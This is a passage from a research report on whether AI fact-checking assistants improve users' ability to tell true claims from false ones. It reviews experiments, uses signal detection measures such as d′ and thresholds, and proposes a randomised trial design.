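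The link between guiding questions and accuracy is weak evidence that the questions help. The researchers had a language model label the chatbot's tactics, then calculated dozens of correlations between those tactics and accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions had a correlation of 0.29 with accuracy after the conversation, just past the usual threshold for significance, but a correlation of 0.46 with accuracy before it. The chatbot may have asked more guiding questions when users were already good at spotting fakes.

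Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with fractions. Participants who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Both kinds of user had scored about the same on the first test, but they chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

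Randomised tests of guidance are less encouraging for fact-checking. The Socratic chatbot in the three-country experiment asked questions at every step, but its users showed no lasting advantage. People who explored claims with Althea's guidance did no better on new claims than people who were given a ready-made verdict. In the same experiment, people who had tried more ways of checking a claim in the first session were no more accurate ten days later.

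One reason may be that an assistant can ask a question without getting the user to think about it. When the Socratic chatbot asked an American participant to describe the Amish parade photograph, the participant replied that it "was a good topic", and the chatbot moved on to the next step. Guidance has done somewhat better in mathematics, where a wrong answer is easier to notice. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 designed as a tutor, and it caused less harm than the ordinary version.

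## Which study designs can separate the answers

An experiment on AI assistance has to rule out several other explanations before it can show that users' judgment improved. No experiment so far has ruled them all out. The table lists the relevant features of ten experiments.

| Experiment | Claims in the test | Source of the assistant's errors | Same content without conversation | New claims without the assistant | Delay | Measure |
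|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | 20 true, 20 false | Its own mistakes | Text only | No | None | Yes or no |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Own conspiracy theory, almost always false; 3 true ones on a list | Always argued against the theory | No | Listed theories not discussed | 10 days and 2 months | 0–100 |
| Costello and colleagues | Own theory, 91% false and 2% true | Randomly assigned side | No | Other theories | None | 0–100 |
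| Jones and colleagues | Two-choice questions | Assigned side | One-line hint | No | None | Choice and confidence |
| Nahar and colleagues | 3 correct answers, 6 with errors | Errors written in advance | Text only | No | None | 1–5 |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 8 true, 8 false | Its own mistakes | Search engine instead | Topics not researched | None | 1–7 |
| Proma and colleagues | 1 true, 2 false per person | None, always right | Text only | No | None | 1–5 |
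| *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* | 2 real, 2 fake per test | Almost none | No | Yes | 2 weeks between sessions | Real or fake, and confidence |
| Jaidka and colleagues | Mostly false, exact mix unclear | Its own mistakes | Written explanation | Yes | 1 week | Two 1–5 ratings |
| Churina and colleagues | 2 true, 6 false, 2 partly true | Its own mistakes | AI summary | Yes | 10 days | Share correct |

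None of these experiments both varied the assistant's errors at random and tested people later, without the assistant, on new claims.

### What each missing feature leaves open

If a test has few or no true claims, better judgment and added skepticism explain a fall in belief equally well. This is the main gap in both conspiracy experiments. Participants who notice that most of the claims are false can also score well by doubting all of them.

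An assistant that is always right creates a different problem, because a person who copies its answers scores the same as one who weighs its arguments. Letting the assistant make its own mistakes only partly solves this, since those mistakes tend to fall on unusual claims. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, people who had not seen the AI's answer did worse on disputed cases when the AI was wrong, so the AI tended to fail on cases that people also found hard. To separate the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of a hard claim, researchers have to give some participants a right answer and others a wrong answer about the same claim.

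Conversations are harder to study than written fact-checks because each participant helps write them. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that randomly assigning people to a conversation shows the effect of the assignment, but not the effect of what the chatbot said. In its example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot will probably have very different conversations. In fact-checking, a user who already doubts a false claim may ask sharper questions and get better evidence. Better evidence would then be correlated with better judgments, even if it had changed nobody's mind.

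A comparison group that reads the same material as plain text helps separate the effect of the format from the effect of the content. Ash and colleagues came close by comparing their voting chatbot with an ordinary digital voter guide. Most of the other experiments changed the content along with the format. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, for instance, students who got hints read one line, while others had a five-minute argument.

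Only a test on new claims can show whether users learned to judge claims or just learned the answers to some. A test right after a long conversation may also measure tiredness or unusual alertness. Delaying the test helps only if a comparison group takes the same tests at the same times, because otherwise the later claims may be harder. The four-week study had no such group.

Finally, a yes-or-no answer gives only one point on an ROC curve, and an average rating can change because people have become more confident. Participants in the four-week study rated their confidence from 0 to 100 with each judgment. The paper mainly reports differences in accuracy, but all 4,536 judgments are online, and anyone could use them to draw ROC curves.

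### A trial that could decide the question

The following trial would close most of these gaps.

1. Collect 120 claims, half true and half false, with equal numbers that suit the political left and right. The true claims should be about as unfamiliar as the false ones. Show the source of each claim, as a reader would normally see it.
2. Have everyone judge 40 of the claims alone, on a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true".
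3. Randomly assign participants to have no assistant, a written fact-check or a chatbot. The chatbot's first message is identical to the written fact-check, and its later messages draw only on a fixed file of evidence about the claim.
4. Within each of the two assisted conditions, give half of the participants an assistant that is always right. Give the other half one that is wrong about a fifth of the claims, chosen at random for each person, with as many errors on true claims as on false ones.
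5. Hold four weekly sessions with ten new claims in each. Participants with an assistant judge the claims with its answer in view, and the others judge them alone.
6. Two weeks after the last session, have everyone judge the remaining 40 claims without help.

Different participants should get the claims in different orders, so that each claim appears equally often at every stage. Otherwise, participants could seem to lose skill only because the last claims were harder. Seabrooke and colleagues did something similar by reversing the order of two headline sets for half of their participants.

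*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes a chatbot that would suit the third step. It starts with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, keeps its answers under 300 words, cites at least three sources and ends with follow-up questions. The researchers limited its searches to news outlets of a chosen political leaning and adjusted its wording to match, which let them vary its slant without changing the format. A larger trial could add such versions to see whether a slanted assistant widens the gap between users' thresholds for believing each party's claims.

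A study needs a group without an assistant even if it mainly compares chatbots with text. Taylor and Richey could show that ChatGPT users had learned something only because they also tested people who had no help.

The planned errors raise an ethical problem because researchers have to correct the false answers. Warning participants before the final test that the assistant was sometimes wrong may make them more skeptical, but waiting until after it would leave them with false beliefs for weeks. Participants whose assistant was always right need no warning, so their final results measure learning more cleanly. Results from the other participants show how well people tell right advice from wrong.

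The results would distinguish several outcomes:

- If the assistant only lends users its accuracy, the area under their ROC curve will rise in the weekly sessions, but in the final test it will be no larger than in the group without an assistant.
- If users learn to judge claims, their area in the final test will be larger than that group's.
- If they miss out on practice, they will fall behind that group but not below their own starting level. If they lose skill, they will fall below both.
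- If they only become more or less believing, their thresholds will move and the areas will stay the same.

### Why a few claims per person are not enough

Researchers can't measure one person's sensitivity well with a handful of claims. If a person judges N true and N false claims, the standard error of their d′ is roughly:

SE(d′) = √{[H(1 − H)/φ(z(H))² + F(1 − F)/φ(z(F))²] / N}

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. For the invented user, who believes 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the part in square brackets is about 3.3. With five claims of each kind, the margin of error for his d′ is about ±1.6. With 20 of each, it is about ±0.8, almost as large as his improvement from 0.78 to 1.70 with the best assistant. To narrow the margin to ±0.2, he would have to judge about 320 claims of each kind.

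The threshold (c) is easier to measure than sensitivity (d′). Because c is half the sum of two converted rates and d′ is their difference, the standard error of c is half as large. Hubeny and colleagues had participants judge 80 headlines each, and the scores' reliability (how consistently the test ranked people, on a scale up to 1) was 0.91 for c and 0.68 for d′. A small study will therefore detect a change in threshold more easily than an equal change in sensitivity. When such a study reports more skepticism and "no improvement in discernment", the second finding may only mean that the study had too few answers to detect an improvement.

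When participants score perfectly, the usual correction for rates of 0% and 100% puts a ceiling on d′, creating a bias that adding participants cannot remove. In a test with two real and two fake items, the size used in the four-week study, the corrected rates can only be 25%, 50% or 75%, so nobody can score a d′ above 1.35, however good their judgment. An assistant that raised everyone's true d′ from 2 to 3 would appear to have raised it by much less.

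A multilevel model avoids most of this by analysing everyone's answers together. Let T be +½ for a true claim and −½ for a false one, and let A be 1 if the person has the assistant and 0 if not. The model is:

z(probability of answering "true") = −(c + Δc × A) + (d′ + Δd′ × A) × T

Δc is the assistant's effect on the threshold, and Δd′ is its effect on sensitivity. The model allows both c and d′ to vary between people, and some claims to be more believable than others. Someone with a perfect score on four items no longer needs a correction, because the model combines their few answers with estimates from everyone else's. Puebla and colleagues used a model of this general type to analyse answers about COVID-19 headlines. With confidence ratings, the model has several thresholds instead of one.

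A statistical model needs to account for differences between claims as much as differences between people. In a model that leaves out the differences between claims, a result from four headlines can look as certain as one from 400, provided enough people judged the headlines.

These formulas can also be used to estimate how large the trial should be. Suppose people differ in sensitivity as much as they did in the study by Hubeny and colleagues, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.15 in d′, close to what people gained from researching a topic in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. For an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 230 people per group if the final test had 20 true and 20 false claims, or about 1,300 if it had two of each. With the 40-claim test, the proposed five-group trial would have to start with roughly 1,500 people in total if a quarter of them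 dropped out. Differences between claims would raise that number.

### When the two bell curves have different spreads

The ordinary formula for d′ assumes that impressions of true claims vary as much as impressions of false ones. If they don't, d′ depends on the threshold, which is exactly what it is supposed to avoid. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, recommend a different measure for such cases:

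d_a = μ / √[(1 + σ²)/2]

Here, μ is the distance between the peaks of the true claims' curve and the false claims' curve, and σ is the spread of the true claims' curve, with the spread of the false claims' curve set to 1. If the spreads are equal (σ = 1), d_a equals d′.

In one of their illustrations, μ and σ are both 1.5, so d_a is 1.18. A person with a lenient threshold gets an ordinary d′ of 0.67, and the same person with a strict threshold gets 1.33. In a study of news, a reader who had only become more skeptical would therefore appear to have doubled his sensitivity.

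Miyoshi and colleagues then re-analysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether they saw a faint pattern or letter. The ordinary d′ averaged 1.85, compared with 1.43 for d_a, and the overestimate was larger for people with stricter thresholds. The problem may be smaller for news, because equal spreads are a safer assumption when people sort things into two kinds than when they detect whether something is there, and judging claims true or false seems closer to sorting.

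The trial's six-point ratings would answer the question for its own claims. They give five points on the ROC curve, which should lie on a straight line with a slope of 1/σ after the hit rates and false-alarm rates are converted to z-scores. Miyoshi and colleagues obtained similar estimates from response times by treating fast answers as confident ones. Their method could be used on older experiments that recorded only yes-or-no answers and times, but not on the parts where participants were given a chatbot's answer to read.

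### Separate scores for distrust and naivety

Researchers who want a ready-made test can use the Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST) by Maertens and colleagues. It has ten real and ten fake headlines and takes about two minutes. The real headlines come from sources such as Reuters and the Pew Research Center. GPT-2, an early language model, wrote the fake ones, including "New Study: Clear Relationship Between Eye Color and Intelligence".

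The test gives five scores. One is the total number of correct answers, and two others count the correct answers on real and on fake headlines separately. The last two, distrust and naivety, measure which way a person leans. Distrust is the number of "fake" answers beyond half of the test, and naivety is the number of "real" answers beyond half. The invented user would get these scores on average:

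| | Correct, out of 20 | Distrust | Naivety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 13.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Assistant that makes him skeptical | 12.6 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Assistant that makes him discriminating | 16.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Assistant that makes him credulous | 12.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

Two scores for the lean are useful when an assistant affects people differently. If half of a group became more distrustful and the other half more naive, the average c might not change, but average distrust and average naivety would both rise. However, the scores depend on d′ as well as the threshold. With c fixed at 0.60, a person with a d′ of 0.78 gets an average distrust score of about 4.2, and a person with a d′ of 3 gets about 1.7, because someone who can easily tell real from fake has fewer doubtful cases in which to lean either way.

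Maertens and colleagues gave an eight-headline version of their test to 421 American players of the Bad News game. After playing, the players recognised 0.28 more of the four fake headlines and 0.17 fewer of the four real ones. Distrust rose by 0.31, though the researchers had expected it to fall, and naivety fell by 0.14. The total score rose by 0.11, which chance could explain. A test with only fake headlines would have shown the improvement but not the poorer recognition of real headlines.

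In a trial of chatbots, the Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST) would work best as an extra test that participants take without the chatbot. The 20-item version had a reliability between 0.70 and 0.81 in four national samples, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the eight-item version. Maertens and colleagues warn that MIST measures a general and fairly stable trait, so it may miss small effects. Its headlines are also public, so an assistant may already have the answers in its training data.

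### When a changed threshold is an improvement

People benefit from moving towards the threshold that best suits their circumstances, even though this report has so far treated a change in threshold as separate from better judgment.

The best threshold depends on how common false claims are and how much each kind of error costs. Let β be the ratio of false claims to true ones, multiplied by the cost of believing a false claim and divided by the cost of rejecting a true one. For a claim that gives an impression of strength x, the height of the true claims' curve divided by the height of the false claims' curve is e^(d′x). Believing the claim is the better bet when this ratio is greater than β, so the best threshold is:

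c = ln(β) / d′

If true and false claims are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, β is 1 and the best threshold is zero. The best threshold is negative if most claims are true and positive if most are false.

The skeptical assistant in the first example lowered the share of true claims the user believed from 60% to 42%, and the share of false claims he believed from 30% to 16%. If 95% of the claims he meets are true, his accuracy falls from 60.5% to 44.1%. If only 20% are true, it rises from 68% to 75.6%. His d′ is the same throughout, so whether the assistant makes him more accurate depends on the share of claims that are true, with a break-even point of about 44%.

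His best thresholds, if both errors cost the same, are rather extreme:

| Share of claims that are true | β | Best c | True claims he should believe | False claims he should believe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | −3.77 | nearly all | nearly all | 95% |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| 20% | 4 | 1.78 | 8% | 2% | 80% |

With a d′ of only 0.78, his impressions carry so little information that he does best by believing nearly everything in the first case and almost nothing in the last. For a reader who is better at telling true claims from false ones, the best threshold is less extreme. With a d′ of 1.70 and 20% of claims true, it is 0.82, at which he believes about 51% of true claims and 5% of false ones and is right 86% of the time.

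The harm from each kind of error can reverse the answer. Wrongly believing that a supplement cures cancer may do someone far more harm than wrongly doubting a football result. When 95% of claims are true, the skeptical assistant still helps the user if believing a false claim is more than about 24 times as harmful as rejecting a true one. That is plausible for some medical claims but not for most news.

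A user can also learn to apply different thresholds to different sources. Suppose half of the claims he reads come from a source that is right 90% of the time and half from one that is right 20% of the time. If he uses a threshold of −0.4 for the reliable source and 0.6 for the other, he will believe about 72% of all true claims and 20% of all false ones. His overall d′ rises from 0.78 to 1.42, although he is no better at telling true from false within either source. An assistant that taught him which sources to trust would have improved his judgment in the ordinary sense. The trial should therefore show users where each claim comes from.

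### How many of the claims people meet are true

Most news that people read is probably true. Maertens and colleagues acknowledge that a typical news diet contains more real news than fake, and they use equal numbers in their test only so that it measures the ability to recognize real news and the ability to recognize fake news equally well. Finding the exact proportion of true news would require checking a representative sample of everything people read, including the many claims that fact-checkers would not normally check.

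The share of true claims among those users take to an assistant may vary widely. In the study of Grok on X, about 53% of the posts that got a definite verdict were true, if we use Perplexity's verdicts to correct for Grok's errors. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, only 2% of the theories participants chose to discuss were true.

One reason for the difference is that people tend to ask about what they doubt. If a user estimates probabilities well and asks only about claims that seem as likely to be false as true, about half of the claims he asks about will be true, even if nearly everything else he reads is accurate. But people's estimates can be badly off. Participants in the first study by Costello and colleagues rated their theories 55 out of 100 on average, although almost all of the theories were false. For claims like these, a general rise in skepticism is an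 improvement for nearly everyone, even though it would not raise d′.

Doubt also does not always lead people to check the false claims. In the headline experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, participants who could choose when to see ChatGPT's answer did not open it significantly more often for false headlines than for true ones. However, they chose from a fixed list with a button under every headline, which is much easier than deciding to copy a claim into a chatbot.

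Many users never ask an assistant whether a claim is true. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of what users wrote in political conversations with AI. In such conversations, most of the claims users have to judge are the assistant's own. The share of those claims that is true is the assistant's accuracy, so if the assistant is accurate, the best threshold for believing a claim is low.

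The trial's equal mix of true and false claims cannot reproduce all these settings. Participants may adjust to the mix and use different thresholds than they would at home, although the differences between groups would still be informative. To find out whether a change in threshold helps, researchers would also need people to check two random samples, one of the claims users read and one of the claims they take to an assistant. A user might rightly become more skeptical of the posts he asks about, then apply the same threshold to a reliable newspaper and reject much of what is true in it.
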